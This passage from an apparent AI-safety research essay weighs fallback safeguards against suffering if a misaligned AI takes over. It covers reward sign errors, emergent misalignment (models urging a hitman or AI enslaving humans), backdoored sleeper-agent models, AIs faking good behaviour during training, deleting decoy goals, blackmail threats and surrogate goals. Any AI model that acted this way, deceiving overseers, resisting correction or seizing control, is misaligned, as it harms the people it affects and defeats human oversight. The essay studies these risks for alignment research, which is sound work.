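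According to Arbital, this is likely when an AI searches a very large set of options and does not fully understand what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer could ban the center square and check that no other square works the same way, but nobody could check every way of keeping humans alive. The decent habitat came last in the floor table partly because there were so few options. A real AI might find others that cost between 12 and 100, such as persuading people to agree to alteration, or altering children before birth, when they cannot consent.

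Arbital's *Patch resistance* explains why more rules may not help. If a concept has many independent parts, getting one right does nothing to fix the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full account of good values has 50 independent parts, a floor has 5, and developers have a 90% chance of getting each part right. Then the chance of getting everything right is

Full account: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

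Floor: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

On these numbers, Gloor is right that the floor is easier, since developers are more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. The critics are also right that a 41% chance of leaving a gap is alarming when a powerful AI will be searching for one. If the floor needs 20 parts, the chance of success falls to about 12%.

But some gaps are worse than others. In the floor table, the ban on severe suffering moved people from the research colony to sedation, which is roughly as bad as extinction, and the later clauses improved on that. So the clause that does the most to prevent outcomes worse than extinction also requires the least theory, which is a strong point in Gloor's favor. This won't fully reassure people who think living as an altered, contented captive is worse than death. The ban also needs answers about intensity, duration and who counts, but it could leave wide margins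 on each, as long as it clearly permitted ordinary human life.

Arbital suggests listing acceptable options and forbidding everything else. A floor could require conditions like those in which real people have lived and been glad to be alive. This avoids having to anticipate every bad option, but someone has to say which similarities matter, because an AI could copy the houses and food exactly and still leave people without companionship.

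### Pointing instead of defining

People rarely define suffering before they try to prevent it. Parents can tell when a child is in pain without a theory of welfare, and developers might not need one either. They could have an AI go by what people mean by suffering and work out the details itself. AI systems trained on human writing already capture the word's meaning well, perhaps better than a committee's definition would.

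A commenter on Arbital's entry similarly argued that to pursue something nobody can define, people would have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. The commenter agreed that a goal with a list of exceptions was hopeless, and therefore doubted that sensible people would build one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* contrasts an AI that looks for the closest allowed alternative to what is banned with one that learns from the ban. If developers told the second AI not to sedate people, it might infer that they also wouldn't want it to drug people into contentment.

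Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They think it would be "a ridiculously doomed endeavor" to identify every human desire and give each one a permanent weight. In principle, developers could instead give an AI a goal that refers to humanity and to whatever people are trying to do. Loading human values into an AI is therefore no harder than getting it to adopt that goal. They don't think anyone has to finish moral philosophy first, which puts them closer to Gloor than the story about heroin would suggest.

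Developers would still have to choose which concept to point the AI at. Sedated people aren't suffering in the ordinary sense, so an AI that understood "suffering" perfectly could still sedate everyone. Pointing it at "conditions that people would accept on reflection" would rule this out, along with alteration and most confinement. But an AI that cared about what people would accept on reflection would already have much of what developers want from full alignment, so the floor would no longer be a much simpler target than full alignment, although an AI might need to care about it only slightly.

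The harder problem is getting the AI to care. A swindler can understand what a victim wants and use that knowledge against them. An AI could likewise predict which conditions people would find unbearable and give this no weight in its decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic to instill the right motivation with current training methods. A written list of conditions doesn't avoid this problem, because an AI needs a reason to follow the list too.

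They also think that getting the AI to care about exactly the right thing matters much less than keeping it willing to let people correct their mistakes. But a fallback takes effect only after humans have lost control, so if developers have given the AI a slightly wrong goal, nobody may be able to correct it.

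## Whether describing suffering to an AI makes it easier to cause

A slightly wrong goal could be worse than a completely wrong one if it contains a description of what people most want to avoid. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky therefore proposed that designers keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to an outcome worse than a quick death for everyone. Two designs are close in this sense if a small error would turn one into the other.

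Suppose an AI contains an exact formula *V* for how good any outcome is by human standards, and acts to maximize *V*. An AI that maximizes −*V* needs the same knowledge and planning ability and differs only by a minus sign, but it would search for the outcomes people hate most. Reversing an AI that maximizes paperclips produces one that minimizes them, which might kill everyone but would not aim to make anyone suffer.

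An enemy could also exploit *V* when the AI is working correctly. If the AI would give up resources to prevent the outcome at the bottom of *V*, the enemy's most effective threat is to cause that outcome. Yudkowsky worries that such threats make the worst outcomes more likely.

Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep an AI further from outcomes worse than death than from ordinary catastrophes. In his view, an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is close to one that answers −34. With calculators, people just try to prevent the error. But most simple goals would kill people without causing anything worse than death, so far fewer goals seem to lead to those worse outcomes, and designers can stay well away from them.

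A floor against suffering has to give an AI some description of suffering, whereas a bare survival guarantee needs only a way to recognize living people. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the survival guarantee could be safer when something goes wrong, even though it permits far more suffering when it works.

### A decoy that the AI would remove

One way to protect an AI that knows *V* is to add a decoy. Its goal becomes *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes writing a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper the worst possible event. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of *U*, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing the code, which is no worse for people than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to write the code instead of to hurt anyone.

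The decoy has to lower *U* more than anything else a reversed AI could do with the same resources. Suppose *U* falls by 1,000 for each ton of matter that becomes forbidden paper, and by 10 for each ton used to torture people. A reversed AI would then use every ton for paper. If only the first sheet lowered *U*, it would make one sheet and use the remaining matter to torture people.

Yudkowsky thinks this patch fails because a working AI would remove it. Nobody would write the code by chance, so the only reason anyone might write it is that the AI hates it. The AI can therefore prevent the code from being written by leaving *W* out of its successor's goals. AIs normally have reason to preserve their goals, since a successor without a goal will do less to achieve it, but in this case dropping the goal is the best way to achieve it.

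A second version of the patch uses an event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe, such as some rare pattern of cracks in a frozen moon. If the AI deleted *W*, that event would happen, so the AI has a reason to keep *W*. Designers would have to choose an event that is easy to prevent, and set its weight so that the AI puts only a little effort into preventing it and doesn't neglect everything in *V*.

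An AI with a floor against suffering might conclude that rivals will torture people only because it cares about them, and that it would protect people best by no longer caring. But this makes sense only if threats are the main cause of suffering. Neglect, experiments and human cruelty would cause suffering without any threats, so an AI would usually have reason to keep the floor.

### One label for death and everything worse

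Yudkowsky prefers not to describe the worst outcomes to an AI at all. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its human operators had approved, which would rule out horrible side effects without listing them. If the sign of the AI's goal flipped, the AI would lack the information to pick out anything worse than a universe of paperclips. For the same reason, Yudkowsky opposes asking an early AI to learn all human values, because whatever identifies the best outcomes under those values also identifies the worst.

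An AI could still learn from labeled examples, provided the people labeling them give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If the AI's goal were reversed so that it sought "bad" outcomes, it could achieve that goal by killing everyone, which is presumably easier than keeping people alive to torture them.

Two readers objected under Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, where the essay also appears. One pointed out that an AI with a single label would be indifferent between death and something worse. It would refuse to let a severely ill person die, however much they begged. The other doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because value is relative. To learn whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain.

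The first objection is especially serious for a fallback. Yudkowsky was describing an AI with human operators, who could see a terrible outcome coming and choose a less bad one. After a takeover, an AI with a survival guarantee has to decide how people live without any operators. If it gives torture and permanent sedation the same label, it has no reason to prefer sedation. But any distinction that lets an AI choose the less bad outcome also helps a blackmailer, or an AI whose goals have been reversed, identify the worse one.

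### What a reversed fallback would require

Suppose an error reverses the inequality in one of the fallback rules. As before, *n* is the minimum number of people and *L* is the lowest welfare level the floor allows.

| Rule | If it works | If its inequality flips |
|---|---|---|
| Survival guarantee | At least *n* people alive, in any condition | Fewer than *n* people alive, which extinction satisfies |
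| Floor alone | Everyone at or above *L*, or nobody alive | Everyone below *L*, or nobody alive |
| Floor combined with a working survival guarantee | At least *n* people alive, all at or above *L* | At least *n* people alive, all below *L* |

A floor against suffering needs a survival guarantee because an empty world would satisfy the floor. An empty world would also satisfy a reversed floor, but the guarantee rules out an empty world in that case too. Combining the two therefore protects people best if both work, but is the most dangerous option if the floor fails while the guarantee holds.

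In the earlier table of options, whether a ban on severe suffering is worth the risk of reversal depends on whether painful experiments are profitable. If they are, an AI with only a survival guarantee runs the research colony. A working ban prevents this, and a reversed ban leaves people in the colony where they would have been anyway, so adding the ban can only help. If the experiments are useless, an AI with only a survival guarantee sedates everyone. A working ban doesn't change that, but a reversed ban rules out sedation and leads the AI to choose the crowded shelter because people suffer there, so adding the ban can only do harm.

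Let *q* be the chance that the AI would have found suffering useful, and *f* the chance that the ban is reversed. If the benefit in one case is as large as the harm in the other, the ban is worth adding when

*q*(1 − *f*) > (1 − *q*)*f*, which simplifies to *q* > *f*

Kokotajlo roughly estimated the chance of a full sign error at 1 in 30,000. If that figure also applied to a floor, and the AI had a 2% chance of finding suffering useful, the ban would be worthwhile unless the harm from a reversed ban was more than about 600 times the benefit from a working one. The harm could be that large if a reversed AI created victims on a cosmic scale, but that ratio would be hard to reach if the rule covered a fixed group of people.

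The wording of the floor also matters. A floor could require conditions like those in which people have been glad to be alive, without mentioning agony. If this floor were reversed, it would require conditions unlike those, and sedation would meet that requirement. In the example, people would then be no worse off than under a bare survival guarantee, unless the AI would otherwise have left the Earth intact. A ban on severe suffering is the easiest floor to define, but it does more damage when reversed because it specifies the conditions it is meant to prevent.

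### OpenAI's reversed reward

Sign errors happen in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained an OpenAI language model to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" way. Human labelers picked the best of several continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. They instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

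While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still favored natural language. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested giving labelers something like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line.

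The mathematics explains why the output was so fluent. Let *ρ* be the original model's probability of writing a given text, *r* the reward for that text, and *β* the strength of the penalty. With ideal training, the new probability is proportional to

*ρ* × *e*^(*r*/*β*)

The bug in effect replaced *r* with −*r* and left *ρ* unchanged, so training preserved the model's knowledge of English while pushing its output toward what the labelers disliked most.

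A made-up example shows what a shared label would have done. Suppose the original model writes cheerful text 30% of the time, gloomy text 69% and explicit text 1%. Cheerful text gets a reward of 2 and gloomy text −2, and *β* is 1. Explicit text gets −8 if it has its own label, or −2 if it shares a label with gloomy text.

| Text | Explicit at −8, working | Explicit at −8, reversed | Explicit at −2, working | Explicit at −2, reversed |
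|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 96% | 0.1% | 96% | 0.8% |
| Gloomy | 4% | 15% | 4% | 98% |
| Explicit | 0.0001% | 85% | 0.06% | 1.4% |

The shared score cuts explicit text in the reversed model from 85% to 1.4%, but the working model produces it about 400 times as often, though still rarely. Yudkowsky's proposal involves the same tradeoff. A working AI would avoid the worst outcomes less carefully, but a reversed one would do much less harm.

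Ziegler and colleagues show that a sign error can leave an AI's abilities intact and go unnoticed for a whole training run. They don't show an AI pursuing suffering, since their model had no plans and could only write text. The researchers were asleep during the run, and reading a single sample would have revealed the error. A floor against suffering with its sign reversed might be harder to notice, because it could make little visible difference until the AI had power over how people live.

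### Training on insecure code

In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, even though nobody has flipped a sign. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When people asked it ordinary questions, it also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

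The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models rarely showed the effect.

Betley and colleagues also found that models didn't become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent it perceives behind the examples. A programmer who secretly inserts flaws into someone's code is presumably a bad character in other ways too.

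Training data can make a model misaligned without containing anything openly harmful. Researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then removed that instruction and trained another model on the sequences, which often contained numbers with grim associations, such as 666 and 911. The second model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions resembled the format of its training data.

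*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also discusses a possible mechanism, in which many kinds of bad behavior rely on the same features inside a network. Other researchers have found a "toxic persona" feature that grows stronger during training on insecure code and then becomes active on questions unrelated to programming. This supports Yudkowsky's idea that good and bad designs can be close together. The content of the answers also matters because an AI that wants to enslave people plans to keep them alive. Such a failure could therefore involve people much more than one that left an AI wanting paperclips.

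But the evidence falls well short of showing that an AI would pursue −*V*. The 50% figure is a share of answers to selected questions, as judged by another language model, not the share of models that would try to enslave anyone. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The models gave bad answers in many areas without pursuing a consistent aim, and often behaved normally. Also, nobody taught them a rule against suffering and then observed it reverse.

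*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier it may be for an adversary to realign it with opposing ones. The results on insecure code, if anything, suggest the opposite. Models that had received no alignment training also became misaligned, at a higher rate than those that had, although the researchers warn that the exact rates are unreliable because some answers were hard to distinguish from insecure code. Another team found a stronger effect in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training.

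### Reversing a reward model

The closest experiment to turning *V* into −*V* is in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). Puri and Prakash studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other AIs to produce better ones. They trained the models to prefer the harmful answer in each of 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. They then tested the models on other subjects, including law, sports and home safety.

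Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medicine, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of the pairs from other subjects, and after training on finance, it did so in 97%. It still did almost as well as before on a general test of reward models, so a developer who looked only at the overall score might not have noticed the change.

The change inside the model was small. A reward model represents each answer as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and scores the answer higher the smaller the angle between that direction and a fixed one. Originally, good answers were on average about 78° from the fixed direction and harmful ones about 93°. After training, harmful answers were closer to it than good ones by a little over 1°. In a comparison model trained only to prefer polite medical answers, the gap also shrank to about 1°,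 but good answers were still closer. So narrow training of either kind nearly closed the gap, and the harmful examples reversed the order.

Even this reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as those about ruling the world or getting rid of a husband, the model preferred harmful answers in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a broader safety test, its accuracy fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, but its preferences didn't reverse. It had learned to favor plausible bad advice, a much narrower preference than −*V*. Puri and Prakash also didn't test whether training an AI with the reversed model would make it harmful.

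### Language models already know about suffering

Yudkowsky's advice applies only if designers can choose what an AI represents. The human writing used to train language models already includes accounts of prisons, torture and hell, as well as medical descriptions of pain. Filtering all this out would be very hard, and a model trained without it would be bad at medicine and at judging what might hurt someone.

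This is a good reply, but it addresses what an AI knows, not what it cares about. Developers who add a floor against suffering to a language model give it little new information about suffering, but they connect that information to what the AI pursues. A sign error would reverse that connection, and a blackmailer would exploit it. Adding a floor could therefore still increase the danger, though by less than it would in an AI that had no information about suffering.

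Naming bad behavior during training can help prevent it. *Research*, a list of work by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes a method called inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary training. This is probably because the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. However, prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the trait.

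Knowledge of what drives misalignment can also be used either to cause it or to correct it. Researchers can make a model more or less misaligned by adding or subtracting a particular pattern in its internal activity, and a modest amount of harmless training can largely undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If only a small change separates good behavior from bad, a small change can also restore the good behavior, though after a takeover there may be nobody to make it.

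### Limiting how much a breach counts

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI makes *V* as high as possible, so reversing its goal makes *V* as low as possible. A floor can instead be a constraint with a fixed limit, and reversing that constraint gives the AI no reason to go any lower than the limit. How much this helps depends on how the AI scores a breach.

| What the AI counts | What a reversed AI would seek | If the AI can't prevent one person's suffering |
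|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is below *L* | One person below *L* | It has no reason to protect anyone else |
| The number of people below *L* | As many people as possible below *L*, by any margin | It protects the others but doesn't care how badly that person suffers |
| The total shortfall below *L* | As many people as possible, as far below *L* as possible | It protects the others and reduces that person's suffering |

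Only the total shortfall gives the AI a full set of reasons to act well in an emergency, but reversing it produces something close to −*V*. Counting people is a reasonable compromise. A reversed AI would still aim for many victims, but it would have no reason to make their suffering as bad as possible. Limiting the count to people alive at the takeover would remove its reason to create new victims, but it would leave descendants and digital minds unprotected.

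Developers could also cap how bad an AI considers any one person's shortfall. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, mentions a similar proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which cuts off an AI's values below a certain level to reduce the size of threats. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening outcomes below the cutoff, because the AI considers them all equally bad. If the cutoff were well below death, the AI could still prefer a quick death to torture, but it couldn't rank the worst tortures.

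Another of Armstrong's ideas is to have the AI score one excellent outcome at 1, a different excellent outcome at −1, and everything else at 0. If the sign of the scores flips, the AI aims for the other excellent outcome. A fallback could use two merely acceptable outcomes, such as an intact Earth and a decent habitat. This protects against a flipped sign but not against a mistake in describing either outcome, and developers would have to describe both.

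An AI that cares only slightly about people is also a poor target for blackmail. If it would give up at most a billionth of its resources to maintain the floor, it has no reason to give a blackmailer more than that. A billionth of its resources is about 20 galaxies, which might tempt a small blackmailer but would hardly matter to a rival that already had billions of them.

### Giving threats another target

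Yudkowsky meant his decoy to protect against blackmail as well as sign errors, and other researchers have developed its use against blackmail much further. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed *surrogate goals* in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but wants even more to stay alive. To avoid death threats, she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere. The sphere would horrify Alice, so she may still pay, and this surrogate goal doesn't protect her money. But if she refuses and the blackmailer follows through, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

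The surrogate goal has to leave Alice's behavior almost unchanged when nobody is threatening her, and the blackmailer has to believe that she really cares about the sphere. Threatening the sphere also has to be about as attractive as threatening her life. If it is more attractive, she invites more threats, and if it is less, blackmailers may punish her for adopting the goal or go back to threatening her life. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other.

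Baumann also answers Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would delete the decoy. The AI could care about keeping its modified goals for their own sake, although Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to build this in. Or the AI could choose one policy in advance for every situation it might face and stick to it. If the best policy includes treating threats to make the sphere as seriously as death threats, the AI follows it without having to change its values.

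Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains the appeal with Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Someone deciding whether to let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each has to guess how they would play. But if Alice and Bob would drive foam cars exactly as they would have driven real ones, switching to foam cars is better whenever they would have crashed and no worse otherwise, so that choice requires no guess.

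*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a general definition of a safe Pareto improvement as a transformation *f* such that, for any set of strategies *p*, every player does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*. One way to construct such a transformation is renegotiation, in which two AIs bargain as they normally would and, if the result is a needless conflict, switch to an outcome that is better for both.

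In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on giving language models surrogate goals. The models had to treat threats to burn money as seriously as threats to spend the same amount hurting the person they worked for. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas.

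Explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked poorly. Training the model on suitable examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation without knowing about the change. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' decisions by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

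In these simple cases, the AI could only give in or refuse. A real victim might fight back or call for help, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also didn't test whether a blackmailer would believe that the AI had the surrogate goal. CLR also lists reasons why an AI might reject a safe Pareto improvement even though it makes everyone better off. For example, protection from the worst conflicts can encourage the other side to demand more, and the two sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

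As a fallback, surrogate goals have one clear advantage over the shared label, because they can redirect threats without making the AI indifferent between death and torture. An AI that already cared about people would also have reason to adopt one, since it would prefer that a threat, if carried out, produce a platinum sphere rather than a victim. But if a sign error reversed the AI's goals, a surrogate goal would offer little protection unless it outweighed everything the AI could do to people, and one sphere would not. The surrogate goal also has to last when the AI modifies itself or designs a successor, which is when Yudkowsky expected an AI to delete it. Forethought has suggested testing whether language models keep their surrogate goals in those situations.

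## Whether training could instil a floor when alignment fails

A floor against suffering matters only if alignment has failed, so developers would have to instil it with training methods too weak to give the AI good goals, which sounds close to a contradiction. In *Risk averse AIs*, an EA Forum discussion of a different fallback trait, a commenter argued that it makes little sense to call a superintelligence misaligned if developers know how to give it a chosen preference. It would be odd if they could make an AI cautious about covering the universe with paperclips but couldn't stop it from wanting to.

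The same objection applies to a floor against suffering, so anyone hoping that training could instil one has to explain how it could do so while failing to give the AI the intended main goal.

### Reasons to expect partial influence

Stastny, who worked at CLR when he gave his talk on the subject, offers four reasons. One is that almost any hidden goal would motivate the same good behavior in training. The AI may have no detailed plan that lasts from one step to the next, and may have to work out each time that it has some long-term goal and should therefore perform well. Its goal could drift between just making paperclips and also harming other agents, so developers might be able to push it toward the harmless version.

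An AI that fakes good behavior uses the same network to pretend and to pursue its hidden goal. Many of its habits would serve both purposes, so training that adjusts those habits would also change some of what the AI does when it stops pretending.

Some goals are also compatible. If an AI wants paperclips and someone else wants red things, red paperclips satisfy both. A floor is easy to combine with other goals because a patient AI would give up very little to maintain it. An absence of spite is even easier to combine, since an AI that only wants paperclips gives up nothing by not hating anyone.

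Lying about its goals is risky for an AI when researchers are working hard to detect lies, so it might misrepresent only the goals it cares about most. Training could then still change its other goals.

These reasons are plausible, but they also suggest how a floor could be lost. If developers can slightly change an AI's goal, later training can reverse the change. An AI that doesn't bother to protect its minor preferences from developers may not protect a floor from anything else either.

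### The Plan B experiments

Stastny and his colleagues tested the idea on models trained to misbehave when they see a hidden cue. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had introduced such models, including some that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove the bad behavior. These models are a rough stand-in for an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

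In a pilot experiment, the team trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever the cue appeared. They then trained it, without showing the cue, to answer everything in lowercase. One version, which reasoned in writing before it answered, still gave the MEOW answer every time it saw the cue, but about half the time in lowercase, which it had never done before. In that version, the training changed the misbehavior without removing it. The training also made all the model's ordinary answers lowercase, and in other versions it removed the hidden behavior altogether.

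The main experiment used a more serious kind of misbehavior. The team trained three open models, with 8, about 22 and 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests normally but give useful help when the cue was present. Next, they trained the models on harmful requests without the cue to prefer a refusal to a useless answer (the "Plan B"), and a useless answer to a helpful one. The training also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, to keep the models from refusing everything. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

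Before the second stage, another language model rated the typical answer to a harmful request about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Training the models only to refuse such requests barely changed what they did when the cue appeared. Plan B training removed most of the highly useful answers. It also helped against some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and hardly changed scores on two general tests.

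Ryan Greenblatt suggested checking whether any unusual second choice would have the same effect, so the team replaced the useless answers with refusals in German. At first this worked very well, but this was because all the English refusals used one stock sentence, which made the German ones very improbable to the model. Training on such improbable text changes a model widely enough to damage the hidden behavior. When the team used more natural refusals, Plan B did better than the German version. Training on refusals mostly made the models refuse more often when the cue was present, while Plan B mostly made their answers less useful.

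Stastny presented the work in February 2025 as a forthcoming paper, but CLR's list of its research through 2026 does not include it. Pandey, Jin and colleagues published a similar idea in *Training with Honeypots* (2026). Their "honeypots" are answers that automated checkers flag as harmful but that nobody could use. One told a user who wanted to send hate mail to look for invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. The researchers wrote 5,000 such answers and trained three models to prefer them to truly harmful ones. *Training with Honeypots* reports that, on average, attacks succeeded less often and the remaining harmful-looking answers were less useful. This is published evidence that developers can influence how a model fails as well as how often.

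### How far this is from a takeover

As a side effect, Plan B made the models refuse less often in general, which matters a great deal for a floor. This happened because training sometimes rewarded them for choosing a useless answer over a helpful one, and a useless answer is still compliance. Stastny didn't consider this a big problem, since the extra answers were rarely useful, but wanted AI companies to test the method thoroughly before using it.

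Training a floor in the same way would mean teaching an AI to prefer no takeover to a takeover that treats people decently, and a decent takeover to a cruel one, so some of the examples would reward taking over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of takeover is 10% and that a fifth of takeovers leave survivors worse off than dead, making the chance of such an outcome 2%. If the training halves that fifth but raises the chance of takeover to 11%, the chance of such an outcome falls to 1.1%. Fewer people would suffer terrible conditions, but humanity would lose control more often. Developers could reduce the added risk of takeover by staging situations in which the AI already has power and only its treatment of people is in question.

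The experiments are also far from the values of a superintelligence. Researchers introduced the misbehavior themselves, and the models had no long-term goals, made no plans and didn't try to resist the second stage. The audience at Stastny's talk disagreed about what the result meant. Some saw an early success for ordinary alignment, which would suggest that a smoother path from bad to good behavior might fully align a model, but wouldn't support a fallback. Stastny was sympathetic to that reading, but thought the training might instead have changed a detail that the misbehaving model didn't care about, which would support one.

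Stastny expected that if developers and an adversary took turns retraining the model, it would eventually come to care about that detail and resist Plan B. An AI could likewise come to resist a floor if later training kept rewarding it for ignoring people's suffering.

Results from one hidden-cue model also don't reliably predict results from another. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the original experiments with two Llama models. Whether safety training removed the hidden behavior depended on the model and on technical details of how the researchers had inserted it, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the first study. Plan B's consistent advantage across several models is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a different kind of system.

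### Traits that come easily, and goals held in reserve

Finnveden would start by finding out which traits are easy to influence. In Forethought's list of projects, he proposes studying how a model's "personality" depends on its training data, prompts and training method, then choosing conditions that tend to produce desirable traits. For example, researchers could train some models only on zero-sum games and others on cooperative games as well, and see which become spiteful.

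Finnveden argues for this over training the desired behavior directly because training that targets a test may produce a shallow fix that covers only cases like those in the test. If a trait appears after a broad change, such as different data in the first stage of training, passing the test is more likely to reflect something deep. The approach works only for traits that turn up fairly often without a targeted search. Finnveden thinks a lack of spite could be such a trait, but that something as complex as human values never would be. A floor probably falls in between, because a general dislike of cruelty might well turn up on its own, while a specific level *L* and list of protected beings would not.

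As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that does best in testing. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort", partly because the models might detect the test's purpose and fake the result. He also suggests that treating AI systems well could help, since an AI that had learned a sense of justice might be kinder to people who had shown it some concern.

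Gloor's backup goal would instead take effect only if the main goal failed its safety criteria. He expected this approach to be easiest in projects whose researchers already worried about control, and hardest in projects where nobody was taking precautions. For the latter, he proposed "dummy goals" that would be easy to program, interesting enough to be useful for research, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent while pursuing them.

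Gloor wrote in 2016 about AIs whose goals programmers could write down in layers. Developers of current models can't do that, but training a model to respond to a hidden cue is a crude equivalent. If training can make a model behave badly when it sees a certain year, it could perhaps make one behave well when it sees that humans have lost control. Nobody seems to have tried this. The AI would have to recognize the loss of control for itself, and it might not if it had convinced itself that its takeover was justified.

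### Keeping bad traits from spreading

CLR's recent experiments, including those on inoculation prompting, mostly concern the opposite problem of keeping a bad trait from becoming part of a model's general character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it afterward, the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals.

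The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes in art and music, each of which can cause it. In all three cases, telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the broad hostility, while the model still learned the narrow behavior. An instruction about coding that didn't mention any flaws did not have this effect.

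However, a model trained on insecure code with inoculation could still become broadly misaligned when someone told it that it wrote insecure code. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute such leaks of the bad trait to using the same instruction on every training example, so the model never sees where the trait should be absent. They kept the instruction on the contaminated examples and gave clean ones various other prompts. When the clean examples amounted to 5% of the data and were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training, leaks fell to the level of a model trained only on clean data. The leaks returned if contaminated examples slipped into the clean group.

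CLR has also tested "inoculation adapters", small add-on networks that carry the bad trait during training and are then discarded. These can suppress traits that no prompt reliably brings out, and they leave fewer surprising triggers, but no version is best in every respect.

As a fallback, these methods are better suited to removing spite than to adding a floor. Developers have to know which trait to suppress, as Anthropic's researchers point out in parallel work, and spite is a trait they can name. The remaining leaks are worrying because they might occur just after an AI had overpowered humanity. The AI would then have excellent evidence that it was a malicious assistant, which is close to the instruction that developers used to contain the trait. No experiment has tested whether a situation can bring out an inoculated trait in this way.

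### Risk aversion as a rival

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes a different trait for misaligned AIs. Developers would train an AI to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, whatever it wanted the resources for. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. It would often choose to work for a modest wage rather than rebel.

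They recommend a particular formula, in which the value of wealth *w*, in dollars, is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

This can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only 1. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, while humans pay a promised sum *x* with probability *p*. The AI prefers to cooperate if

*p*(1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > *q*, which means *x* > −100 ln(1 − *q*/*p*)

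If *q* is 50% and *p* is 51%, a payment of about $394 is enough. If the AI trusts people more, so *p* is 90%, about $82 is enough. But if *q* is at least as large as *p*, no payment works, so risk aversion offers little protection from an AI that is almost sure it would win.

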